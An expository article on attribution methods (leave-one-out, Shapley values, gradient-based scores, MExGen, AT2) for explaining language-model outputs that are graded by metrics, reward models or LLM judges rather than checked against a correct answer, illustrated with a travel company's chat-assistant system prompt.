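# Token importance for language model outputs that have a score but no correct answer

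## What token importance measures, and what changes when there is no correct answer

Token-importance methods, also called attribution methods, give each word or passage of a text a number for how much it contributed to a chosen quantity. The best-known methods were developed mainly for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Researchers now also apply them to language models, whose output is often an essay, a summary or a piece of advice.

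Suppose a travel company runs a chat assistant on such a model. Before each conversation, the model receives a system prompt with standing instructions to be friendly, keep replies short, work through a concrete example, and never promise a refund. A customer asks how to rebook a cancelled flight, the model writes three paragraphs, and a grader gives the reply 7 out of 10. The company wants to know which instructions helped and which lost the other three points. It has no correct answer to compare the reply with. Many quite different replies would also have scored 7, and some would have scored 9.

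### Why an attribution needs a single number

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. From the embeddings it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes two settings that govern the draw: temperature, which rescales the probabilities, and top-p, which limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. Because the draw is random, one prompt yields many replies with different scores, so any claim about a prompt's score has to be about an average.

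The generator is the model under study. It takes a prompt x and produces a reply y. A metric is any rule, model or procedure that turns the reply into a number, written M(y), or M(x, y) if it also uses the prompt.

Every attribution method measures how a number changes when part of the input changes. Two replies can differ in tone, length and accuracy at once, so comparing them numerically requires first choosing what to measure. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods are each defined by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which number to track as parts are removed, and how to summarize the results as one score per part. The tracked number is the target of the attribution. The framework allows any function that can be evaluated when parts of the input are missing.

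The natural target for a classifier is the score of the label in question, usually the label's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explained an image classifier through the output for its top category. For a translation system, it had to explain the probability of each output token separately, and it attributed the German "und" mostly to the English "and". For a prompt of 500 tokens and a reply of 200, the same procedure produces 100,000 numbers, none of which measures the quality of the reply.

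One can of course add the tokens up. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole response as its target:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum of the token log-probabilities is a single number that exists for any text, good or bad, so it cannot explain why a reply scored 7 out of 10.

When there is a correct answer, importance can also be measured using the model's loss, its error against the true label. Covert and colleagues list several targets based on loss, which show whether a feature made the prediction more or less correct. Without a label, the model's own original answer can instead be treated as the label. Naudot and colleagues did this with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms. They asked the model again with only some of the symptoms included, and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. This method measures influence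 but not quality, because an instruction that made every reply worse would still get positive credit if removing it moved the text away from the bad original.

The same difficulty arises in testing attribution methods. *TokenShapley* (2025) tests a method that credits pieces of a source text for what a model writes. It measures accuracy on three datasets with labels for the right source. For news summaries, it instead measures how far the log-probability of the same summary falls after the sentences the method picked are removed.

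So for the travel company somebody has to choose the target, and the choice largely determines what the attribution can be about.

### The words of the response and the words of the prompt

"Which words mattered for the 7?" is an ambiguous question.

A question about token importance may be about the response. In that case, the analyst takes a finished response, deletes or alters some of its words, and passes it to the metric again. The function under study is M(y), the metric's score for the response y. The generator plays no part, so the analysis would work the same way on a letter written by a human employee.

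Or it may be about the prompt. If the metric reads only the reply, the words of the prompt never reach it. They influence the score by changing which replies the generator is likely to write, and the number to explain is the mean score of those replies:

V(x) = Σ P(y | x) · M(y), summed over all possible replies y

Suppose the grader took off points because the reply opened with "What a wonderful question!" Attribution over the response gives that sentence a negative score, while attribution over the prompt gives one to the instruction "be friendly". Deleting the sentence fixes one reply, but rewording the instruction changes all future replies. An instruction may also correspond to no words in the reply. "Never promise a refund" works by keeping certain sentences out, so analyzing the words that are present won't reveal its effect.

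If the metric also takes the prompt as input, M(x, y), removing part of the prompt can affect the score in two ways. Without "keep replies short", for example, the generator writes longer replies, and the grader may score the same reply differently because its input no longer includes that instruction. Giving the grader the original prompt throughout isolates the effect on the generator.

### Four ways to compute the numbers

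Suppose a text has n parts, numbered 1 to n, which can be tokens, sentences or whole instructions. Let N be the set of all the parts. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the value of the target when only the parts in S are present.

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It removes one part, keeps the rest, and records the change:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

For n parts this takes n + 1 evaluations of the target, and it needs no access to the inside of any model.

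The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start with none of the parts and add them one at a time in some order. Each part changes the target by some amount when it arrives, and the Shapley value of a part is the average of that amount over all n! orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same set S comes before part i gives the usual formula:

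φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

Within any one order, the steps lead from the empty text to the full one, so they add up to the total gain, v(N) − v(∅). The parts' average steps across all orders add up to the same total. An exact calculation needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ sets of parts, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 parts. A system prompt with 20 instructions has more than a million reduced versions, each of which would need new replies and grades. In practice, people sample some of the orders at random.

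The other two methods use derivatives, and therefore need a target F that is differentiable with respect to the embeddings. Gradient times input multiplies each input value by the slope of the target at that point:

GI(i) = xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

For a token, xᵢ is an embedding vector rather than a single number, so the method sums the products over its coordinates. It needs one backward pass through the network, but it measures only the slope at the actual input. That slope can be close to zero where the function has flattened out, even though the token matters.

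Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, collects the slopes along a straight line that runs from a neutral starting point x′ to the real input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The results add up to F(x) − F(x′), much as Shapley values add up to the total gain. Computers approximate the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though their translation system required 100 to 1,000.

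All four formulas depend on what "absent" means. The null input is the neutral text or embedding that stands in for a missing token, and text has no obvious one. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options. Gradient times input makes the choice implicitly, because multiplying by xᵢ amounts to measuring from zero. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice can change the result, using the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each variable ½. Starting from (1, 0), it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct for their own starting points.

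Deleting an instruction also shortens the prompt, which may itself affect the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, therefore ran their experiments twice, once deleting the instruction and once replacing it with neutral filler of the same length. They treated the difference as the effect of the space the instruction takes up.

### An example with two instructions

A simplified version of the company's system prompt has two instructions, A ("keep replies short") and B ("work through a concrete example"). The company generates many replies with neither instruction, with each one alone, and with both, then averages the grades for each version. In this invented example, the mean grade is 4 with neither instruction, 3 with A alone, 7 with B alone, and 5 with both.

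Leave-one-out starts from the full prompt. Removing A raises the mean from 5 to 7, so A gets −2. Removing B lowers it from 5 to 3, so B gets +2. The two values add up to zero, although the full prompt scores one point higher than the empty one.

The Shapley values average the effects of A and B over the two possible orders. If A comes first, it changes the mean from 4 to 3 (−1), and B then changes it from 3 to 5 (+2). If B comes first, it changes the mean from 4 to 7 (+3), and A then changes it from 7 to 5 (−2). The averages are −1.5 for A and +2.5 for B, which sum to the total gain of 1.

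The difference comes from how the instructions interact. Alone, A lowers the mean score by one point and B raises it by three, so one would expect a mean of 6 with both. The actual mean is 5, perhaps because a short reply leaves too little room for a useful example. Leave-one-out always removes an instruction from a prompt that still contains the other, so it subtracts the whole missing point from both A's importance and B's. The Shapley value subtracts half a point from each.

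Both methods are correct. If the company wants to know the effect of deleting A, the leave-one-out figure shows that the mean would rise by 2. The Shapley value is a share of a total, which is useful for purposes such as reporting how much of the prompt's overall benefit is due to each instruction. No single edit to the prompt has an effect of 1.5.

The gradient methods fit the same pattern. Let a be 1 if instruction A is present and 0 if it is not, and define b in the same way for B. All four means then follow from one formula:

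score = 4 − a + 3b − ab

At a = b = 1, gradient times input gives −2 and +2, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, starting from a = b = 0, gives −1.5 and +2.5, the same as the Shapley values. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody can put half an instruction into a prompt, and the results match because it is linear in each variable separately. Neural networks are not, and without that property the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a starting point of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the entire change to x₁, while the Shapley values split it evenly. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

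Interactions can also push the leave-one-out total too high. Naudot and colleagues give an example of two features that are worth nothing separately and 1 together. Removing either one loses the whole value, so leave-one-out credits each with 1, for a total of 2. The total is too low when two instructions mean the same thing in different words. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both get zero.

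Li and colleagues found such a redundant pair in a skill file, a document of rules, examples and scripts that an AI agent reads before it starts a task. The file was for spreadsheet work, and removing either of two entries did little harm, while removing both caused a clear drop. On four benchmarks, their version of the Shapley value, which only uses orders that leave a readable document at every step, summed to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain from the file's contents. The leave-one-out totals ranged from minus 10 times to more than 4 times that gain.

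The good match is mostly evidence that the sampling and the shortcuts did no damage, because steps along an order add up to the total whatever the individual values are. It is much weaker evidence that any particular rule received the right share. The leave-one-out totals are also very noisy, and on two of the four benchmarks their 95 per cent intervals include the measured gain. A program could verify the agents' results in these experiments, so the score was not a matter of taste. It still seems safe to expect redundancy and conflict in real instruction files when the replies are free-form, and to expect that removing one item at a time can miss them.

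### What can serve as the score

So far the 7 out of 10 has come from an unnamed grader. It matters a good deal who or what that is.

The simplest metrics are formulas, such as a word count or the share of sentences that contain a number. A formula can also compare the reply with a reference answer written in advance. ROUGE, long a standard measure for summaries, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. Learned metrics use a neural network instead of counting. BERTScore, for example, compares the embeddings of the reply with those of the reference, so a paraphrase gets credit. Both ROUGE and BERTScore need a reference, which in an open-ended task is only one of many good answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) cites several studies in which metrics of this type correlated poorly with human preferences on long outputs,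 though BERTScore did better than ROUGE.

A reward model gives any reply a single score without needing a reference. Developers train it on human preferences, typically pairs of replies in which a person has picked the better one. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade. The judge in *MaxShapley* (2025), a study of how to share credit among the sources behind a search answer, receives the query, the response and some of the sources, and returns a number between 0.0 and 1.0. It can work with or without a correct answer. Reward models and judges adapt better to what people like than overlap counts do, but they may carry over biases from their training data. People can also grade any output, but they are slow and expensive.

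| Metric | Needs a reference answer? | Has a usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Word count and similar formulas | No | No |
| ROUGE | Yes | No |
| BERTScore | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | No | Yes, with access to its weights |
| LLM judge | Optional | Only with access to its weights |
| People | No | No |

A metric is differentiable if it has a usable gradient with respect to the embeddings of the text it scores. Some metrics in the table are automatic but not differentiable. For example, a word count has no usable gradient because a tiny change to an embedding doesn't change the count by a fraction of a word. A commercial judge that the company can reach only over the internet returns a score, such as "7", but no gradient. The same is true of a program that runs the code in a reply and reports how many tests it passed. Leave-one-out and Shapley values work with all of these metrics because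 they need only the score. However, they require a new score for every reduced version of the text, and if the text is a prompt, each version also needs new replies to score.

For the travel company, then, there are four views on what to explain:

- On the likelihood view the target is log P(y | x), and the attribution explains why the generator wrote this reply, whatever its quality.
- On the differentiable-metric view the target is the score of a metric with a gradient, which one can follow back to the words of the reply and, with more work, to the prompt.
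- On the rescoring view the target is the mean of any automatic score, and one finds the effect of an instruction by changing the prompt, generating new replies and grading those.
- On the human-judgment view the target is what people think of the replies, and an automatic score is of interest only so far as it predicts that.

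## Explaining why the model wrote this output

On the likelihood view, the analyst treats the reply as its own label, as if the model were a classifier that had picked this text as the category, and looks for the parts of the prompt that made it likely. No one has to grade the reply. The travel company would learn which instructions led to the reply it got, but not which ones lost it three points.

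The output's probability is a reasonable target for explaining why the model wrote it. A generator assigns a probability to every possible text, so this target requires no reference answer, reward model or agreement on what a good reply looks like. The probability also comes from the generator alone, while a grade depends partly on the grader. The method carries over directly from classification, because if the reply is a single token that names a category, its log-probability is the usual classification target.

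### The log-probability of a fixed reply

Let y be the reply, with ℓ tokens, and let x′ be the prompt with some parts removed. The target is either the sum of the token log-probabilities or their average:

L(x′) = log P(y | x′)

L̄(x′) = L(x′) / ℓ

The reply stays fixed throughout, even if the generator would write something quite different from the reduced prompt.

For a single reply, the sum and the average give the same ranking, because dividing by ℓ shrinks every importance score by the same factor. The choice matters when comparing replies of different lengths. Suppose that removing an instruction lowers the sum by 10 for a reply of 200 tokens. The whole reply becomes about 22,000 times less likely (e¹⁰), but the average falls by only 0.05, so a typical token becomes about 5 per cent less likely.

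Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, sums the log-probabilities when it explains a language model. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei, et al., 2025) averages them instead, to normalize for length. It uses log-probabilities rather than plain probabilities because the logarithm tends to respond more linearly to changes in the input.

The target takes little computation because the reply already exists. A model can score all 200 tokens of a known text in one pass, whereas writing a new reply of that length takes 200 steps in sequence. The target is also deterministic because no sampling takes place, so the company does not have to average over many replies. However, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that rounding on graphics processors can shift the log-probabilities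 slightly from run to run, and they turned on deterministic settings to prevent it. Finally, the target is differentiable with respect to the prompt's embeddings, so gradient times input and integrated gradients work without modification.

One drawback is that the target depends on the exact wording. If removing an instruction makes the generator more likely to write "you may rebook" than the original "you can rebook", the log-probability of the original falls even though the meaning is the same.

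### When the model returns only text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, and some return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. Even these probabilities may not be enough, because a reply that was likely under the full prompt can contain tokens that are very unlikely under a reduced one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues handle this in MExGen, their framework for explaining generated text. MExGen runs the model again on each reduced prompt and measures how much the new output y′ resembles the original output y. They call any function that turns an output into a number for this purpose a scalarizer. Log-probability is one, and the main scalarizers that need only text are these:

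- Embedding similarity turns each text into a single vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two.
- BERTScore is the metric described earlier, with the original output in place of the reference answer.
- BARTScore gives y′ to a second language model and takes the average log-probability that this model assigns to y.
- The entailment score comes from a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. It is the log-odds that y entails y′, and the experiments combined this with the reverse direction.

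With all four, a high score means only that the output hardly changed, not that it was any good.

These targets take more compute than log-probability because the model has to generate a new output for each reduced prompt. They can also miss small effects. The experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. If removing a phrase makes the original output less probable, but each of its tokens is still the most probable choice, the new output is identical and the phrase gets an importance of zero.

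### Long prompts

A news article can contain hundreds of words, and testing each one would be slow and give results that are hard to read. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first (or paragraphs, if the text is very long), splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and scores everything again. It uses a grammatical parse to divide sentences into phrases of at most about 10 words, then merges fragments that are too short to be useful.

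The analyst can exclude parts of the input from the attribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues excluded system prompts, which they considered usually irrelevant. That makes sense for finding where a summary came from, but the travel company wants to study the system prompt itself. The company could use the method to score instructions instead of sentences, though the experiments did not test that use.

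MExGen offers three ways to compute the scores, all with a cost that grows in proportion to the number of units.

The first is leave-one-out. The second, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME, a well-known method that removes random parts of an input and fits a linear model to the results. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is not. C-LIME finds the weights w that make

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

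as close as possible to the measured target over all the reduced versions, and uses wᵢ as the importance of unit i. Standard LIME takes thousands of samples whatever the length of the text. C-LIME takes about 5 to 10 per unit and never removes more than two or three units at once, which keeps the reduced texts close to the original.

The third, L-SHAP, is a local version of the Shapley value. It measures each unit's effect on the score when only near neighbours can also be removed. With two neighbours on each side, and at most two of them removed at a time, each unit needs at most 22 versions of the text. A text of 30 units then needs at most 660, compared with more than a billion for the exact Shapley value. However, L-SHAP cannot detect redundancy between distant units. If the first and last sentences of an article state the same fact, L-SHAP misses the repetition because it never removes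 both together.

### What the experiments found

In the tests, the models summarized news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from a third, SQuAD. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

To check the scores, they removed units in order from the highest-ranked until 20 per cent of the tokens were gone, and plotted how far the target fell. A larger area under this curve means the method found parts of the text with more effect on the target. The comparison method was PartitionSHAP, from the widely used SHAP library. It produces separate scores for each output token, so they added these up, which gives the same result as explaining the summed log-probability because Shapley values are linear in the target. PartitionSHAP had at least as many model queries as the MExGen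 methods.

| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
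| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

The rows use different targets, so only comparisons within a row make sense. MExGen's methods did better in seven of the eight rows. Of these combinations, Captum's version of LIME could run only on DistilBART with XSUM, where C-LIME clearly beat it with the same units and number of queries.

Leave-one-out came close to the more elaborate methods everywhere. Interactions between sentences may have mattered little, or leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP may all have missed them because each removes at most a few units at a time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP may have won its one row because it removes larger groups. In the first version of the work, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) released under the same title, C-LIME led PartitionSHAP in that row by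 31.7 to 30.7. The order reversed with more examples and somewhat different settings, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

The choice of scalarizer affected the rankings more than the choice among MExGen's three algorithms affected these areas. On XSUM, embedding similarity and BERTScore ranked the parts of an article similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Log-probability agreed less with the text-only scalarizers. Its correlations with them were between 0.43 and 0.58, and were highest for BERTScore and embedding similarity. The question of why the model wrote an output therefore has at least two answers, one about the exact words and one about something closer to their meaning.

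Which answer is better depends on the test. The scalarizer that computed the importance scores generally did best when the same scalarizer measured the damage, as one would expect. Log-probability also did well under the other measures, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it whenever it is available. (Deletion tests have other problems, which come up later.)

An alternative is to ask the model which parts of the article it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with two newer models, Granite-3.3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, by numbering the units and requesting a ranked list. With log-probability as the target, Granite's list scored 9.5 on XSUM, while C-LIME scored 18.9. The gaps were much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, although those comparisons used BARTScore. Its list scored 10.5 on XSUM and 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, while C-LIME scored 12.7 and 14.1.

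All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. A current model might well give a better account of its sources, and it would need to improve only slightly on the DeepSeek figures to match the algorithms. The outputs were also short, because Llama-3 was instructed to summarize an article in one sentence or answer a question in a phrase or a sentence. Three paragraphs of advice depend on a prompt in more ways than a single sentence does, and one similarity score for all three paragraphs could hide most of them.

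### What people thought of the explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed the explanations to 88 self-described machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. The participants read news articles, with colours marking the importance of each passage, and the summaries DistilBART had written. They compared pairs of coloured articles and chose the one in each pair that better explained how the model had generated the summary.

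In the comparison of targets, 57 per cent of the answers favoured BERTScore and 35 per cent favoured log-probability; in the rest, the two were judged identical. The 95 per cent interval for BERTScore's share runs from 50 to 65 per cent, so it only just excludes an even split. BERTScore also won on general preference, by 64 to 31 per cent.

The automatic tests had not shown this advantage, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues stated in the 2024 version. The 2025 version omits this remark and reports that the same user study agrees with the automatic tests. They agree only in part, because participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP even though the two had performed almost equally in the deletion tests. Participants also showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, even though these had scored 13.6 and 9.4 on the same model and dataset.

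The participants could judge only whether the coloured passages looked like a sensible source for the summary, because they could not see the model's probabilities or run it again on a shortened article. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that this measures perceived rather than actual faithfulness. A plausible reason for the result is that readers care about what a summary says, while log-probability also reflects passages that only influenced its phrasing. If so, BERTScore may be the better target for a display that staff will read, and log-probability may be better for predicting what the model will do.

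### Learning from attention

Removing parts of a prompt and running the model again for every reply takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) propose doing most of that computation once per model. Their method, AT2, uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it calculates the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight.

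Earlier research found those attention weights unreliable when used directly as importance scores, partly because the heads do different jobs. In one example, a model had to find the shortest field goal by a particular kicker in an account of an American football game. One head put its weight on 27, 21 and 25, the distances of his three goals, while two others put theirs on passages that seemed unrelated to the question.

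AT2 learns how far to trust each head. For a part s of the prompt, let a(h, s) be the total weight that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the reply. The importance of s is

τ(s) = Σ θ(h) · a(h, s), summed over all heads h

To find the coefficients θ, the researchers remove random parts of the prompts in a set of training examples, measure how the probability of the original reply changes, and fit θ to predict those changes. To explain a new reply, they then need only the attention weights the model has already produced. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have 1,024 coefficients to learn, regardless of how many prompts the company later wants to explain.

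Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The first removes the k highest-scoring parts of the prompt and measures how much the log-probability of the reply falls. The second removes parts at random many times, adds up the scores of the parts that remain, and checks whether these totals rank the reduced prompts in the same order as the reply's actual probabilities do. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every example, with a fraction of the computation. AT2 requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

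### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Every method so far has to decide what "absent" means, and simply deleting a word can leave a broken sentence. Shilpika and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging over all the tokens that could have stood in the same place. Their score for token i of the prompt is

A(i) = log P(y | x) − log Σ B(v) · P(y | x with v in place i), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

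Here B(v) is the probability that token v belongs in place i, given the prompt tokens before and after it. Language models only predict forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate B(v). They multiply the probability of v after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens after v, then rescale the products to add up to 1. A positive score means that the actual token made the reply more likely than a typical replacement would have, and a negative score means that it made the reply less likely.

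The formula limits how high a predictable word can score. The actual token is one of the terms in the sum, so A(i) can never exceed −log B(xᵢ). If the rest of the prompt makes a word 90 per cent certain, that word cannot score above 0.11, however much damage deleting it would do. This limit seems right if importance means information that the rest of the prompt does not supply, but it would mislead a company that wants to know what happens when it deletes the word.

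The method is also slow, since it tries the whole vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven short prompts and eight small models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters. In most cases it did better than five established methods on measures of faithfulness, or came close to them, but seven prompts are too few to rank the methods.

One of their cases shows how such scores can help with debugging. The prompt contained a statement about the Cassini space probe, labeled "Passage", and a question about the probe's launch date. A small Llama model replied "1997?" and then rambled about declarative sentences. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and "entence" was among the tokens the model preferred in its place. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the reply began "The answer is 1997", and even the nonsense word "Passentence"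 worked.

The score only pointed to a sensitive place in the prompt, and it took trying a replacement there to identify the error. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the same muddled reply more likely, which is no reason to expect a better one.

### A likely reply can still be a bad one

The main objection to the likelihood view is that it measures how much a prompt word influences the reply, regardless of whether the reply is good. A word that makes a bad reply more likely therefore gets a high positive importance.

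One of the travel company's instructions is "be friendly", and the reply opened with "What a wonderful question!" In this example, where all the numbers are invented, that opening has a probability of 0.2 with the instruction and 0.001 without it. If removing the instruction doesn't change the probability of the rest of the reply, the instruction's leave-one-out importance is log(0.2 / 0.001), or about 5.3. The grader gives lower grades to replies with such openings, and removing the instruction would raise the mean grade from 7 to 8.

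Without the instruction "never promise a refund", 40 per cent of the replies would promise one and get a grade of 2, while the rest would still get 7, so the mean would fall to 5. The actual reply doesn't promise a refund, so the instruction made it more likely only by ruling out that 40 per cent. This raises the reply's probability by a factor of 1/0.6, so the instruction's importance is log(1/0.6), or about 0.5.

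| Instruction | Importance for the log-probability | Effect on the mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| Be friendly | +5.3 | −1 |
| Never promise a refund | +0.5 | +2 |

When importance is measured by likelihood, the harmful instruction is ten times as important as the valuable one, which protects the company from promising refunds. If the company trimmed its prompt by deleting the least important instructions, it would delete the valuable one first.

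Shilpika and colleagues asked their models "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" and most of the models they highlight answered incorrectly. The method produced importance scores for the wrong answers just as it did for the right ones.

Someone who wants to improve the average reply still needs a quality score as the target, but often the question is where a particular statement came from. If a reply tells a customer that rebooking costs 50 dollars, the company can take the log-probability of that sentence, given the prompt and everything before it in the reply, and look for the line in its policy documents that made the sentence likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe high-scoring sources as a kind of citation that helps a reader check a response. They also use the method to find which of a model's written reasoning steps led to its final answer. If no source has much effect, the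 statement may have come from the model's training, or several sources may contain it.

Likelihood scores can improve output quality indirectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to find and remove unimportant passages from those supplied with each question in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and this improved the models' answers. It probably helped because irrelevant passages distract a model. Removing text is less likely to help with a system prompt, where an instruction such as "never promise a refund" can look irrelevant to almost every reply.

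The approach is most useful to the company after somebody has found fault with a reply, because it can't find the fault itself. If a manager objects to "What a wonderful question!", attributing the log-probability of that sentence to the prompt's tokens will pick out "be friendly".

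## Using a differentiable metric to find which words of the response earned the score

On the likelihood view, attribution could help only after a manager noticed that "What a wonderful question!" was a bad opening. If the travel company's grader is a neural network and the company has its weights, the company can find such sentences automatically. It runs the grader on the unchanged reply and calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each token's embedding. Every token gets a positive or negative number, in the same units as the grade.

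The gradient method takes little compute. For a 200-token reply, it needs one forward pass to calculate the score and one backward pass to apply the chain rule from the score back to all 200 embeddings at once. Leave-one-out would need 201 runs of the grader. The gradient method also doesn't generate new text, so there is no sampling noise to average out.

Unlike a likelihood, the target also measures quality, so a word that makes the reply worse gets a negative number.

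### Which metrics have a usable gradient

Every step from the metric's embeddings to its score has to be differentiable, with a gradient that is nonzero at most inputs. The analyst also needs the metric's weights. The metric splits the response with its own tokenizer, so the resulting tokens may not match those the generator wrote.

BERTScore meets these conditions. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the reference and averages the cosine similarities. The similarity of each chosen pair has a gradient even though choosing the pair is a discrete step, because a tiny change in an embedding almost never changes which match is best.

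Learned quality estimators, which predict human ratings, are differentiable because they are neural networks from end to end. *BLEURT* (2020) describes an early one, made by fine-tuning the language model BERT on ratings of translations and other generated text. This estimator compares a text with a reference, while others, such as TransQuest, use only the original sentence and its translation.

Reward models are usually language models with a new output layer that produces a single number, as Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. Their training on pairs of replies normally uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

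P(y is preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Only the difference between the two rewards r matters here. Adding 100 to every reward would not change any prediction, so Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward has no clear meaning outside a comparison. Attribution partly avoids this problem because it also measures a difference in reward. If a word adds 0.5 to the reward, it adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the model prefers this reply to any given alternative, which raises the odds by about 65 per cent.

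A word count has no usable gradient, and neither does a grade that a program extracts from a judge's written answer. A small change in the embeddings slightly changes the judge's probabilities, but the most likely grade stays the same, say 7, until some threshold, where it jumps to 6 or 8. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

### Using the judge's verdict as the target

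With access to the judge's weights, one can go back a step and use the probability of the grade instead of the grade. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, a method for training on open-ended tasks, give the judge a prompt x, a reply y and one criterion c, and instruct it to answer True or False. Their target is the log-probability of the verdict:

F = log P(verdict | x, y, c)

The judge's verdict is binary, but its probability varies smoothly with the embeddings. That probability is therefore the same type of target as the label's log-probability in a classifier, with the judge as the classifier and the reply as its input.

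If the verdict is False, a positive importance marks a word that counted against the reply. If we instead differentiate the log-odds of True, log P(True) − log P(False), a positive importance marks a word that counted in the reply's favour, whatever the verdict. For a judge that grades from 1 to 10, we can differentiate the average grade, Σ k · P(k), where P(k) is the probability that the judge writes grade k.

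A probability may not measure quality as well as a written grade does. *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared grades written by ChatGPT with the confidence of a related model, text-davinci-003, in answering "yes" to a question about quality. The confidence scores correlated better with human ratings for the coherence of news summaries (0.57 against 0.52), but much worse for relevance (0.28 against 0.46). Chen and colleagues preferred the written grades overall because the confidence scores were bunched in a narrow range. However, the confidence scores did as well or better on pairs of texts of similar quality, possibly because a probability can reflect differences too small to change a whole-number grade. Both models are now obsolete, and the two kinds of score came from different models because ChatGPT's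 probabilities were unavailable, so some of the difference in results may be due to the models.

Many judges also write out their reasoning before the verdict. The analyst can hold that reasoning fixed and differentiate the verdict's probability, but this captures only the direct effect of the reply's words. If the judge wrote "the opening is sycophantic" and then based its verdict on that remark, the gradient misses much of the opening's influence because that influence passed through sampled text.

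### Estimating the effect of removing a token

The gradient describes tiny changes, while the company wants to know what a whole word contributed. A first-order approximation connects the two.

Let E be the embeddings of the whole reply, eᵢ the embedding of token i, and e∅ the embedding of the null input. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define the influence of token i as the drop in the score when the null embedding takes its place:

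I(i) = F(E) − F(E with e∅ in place i)

The length of the text stays the same. The replacement moves one embedding by e∅ − eᵢ, and a Taylor expansion estimates the new score by following the slope over that distance:

F(E with e∅ in place i) ≈ F(E) + ∇ᵢF · (e∅ − eᵢ)

Here ∇ᵢF is the gradient with respect to the embedding of token i, and the dot is an inner product. Substituting this into the definition gives

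I(i) ≈ ∇ᵢF · (eᵢ − e∅)

If the null embedding is zero, the estimate becomes ∇ᵢF · eᵢ, which is gradient times input. The formula uses a single backward pass to estimate a leave-one-out score for every token, where removing a token means replacing it with the null input.

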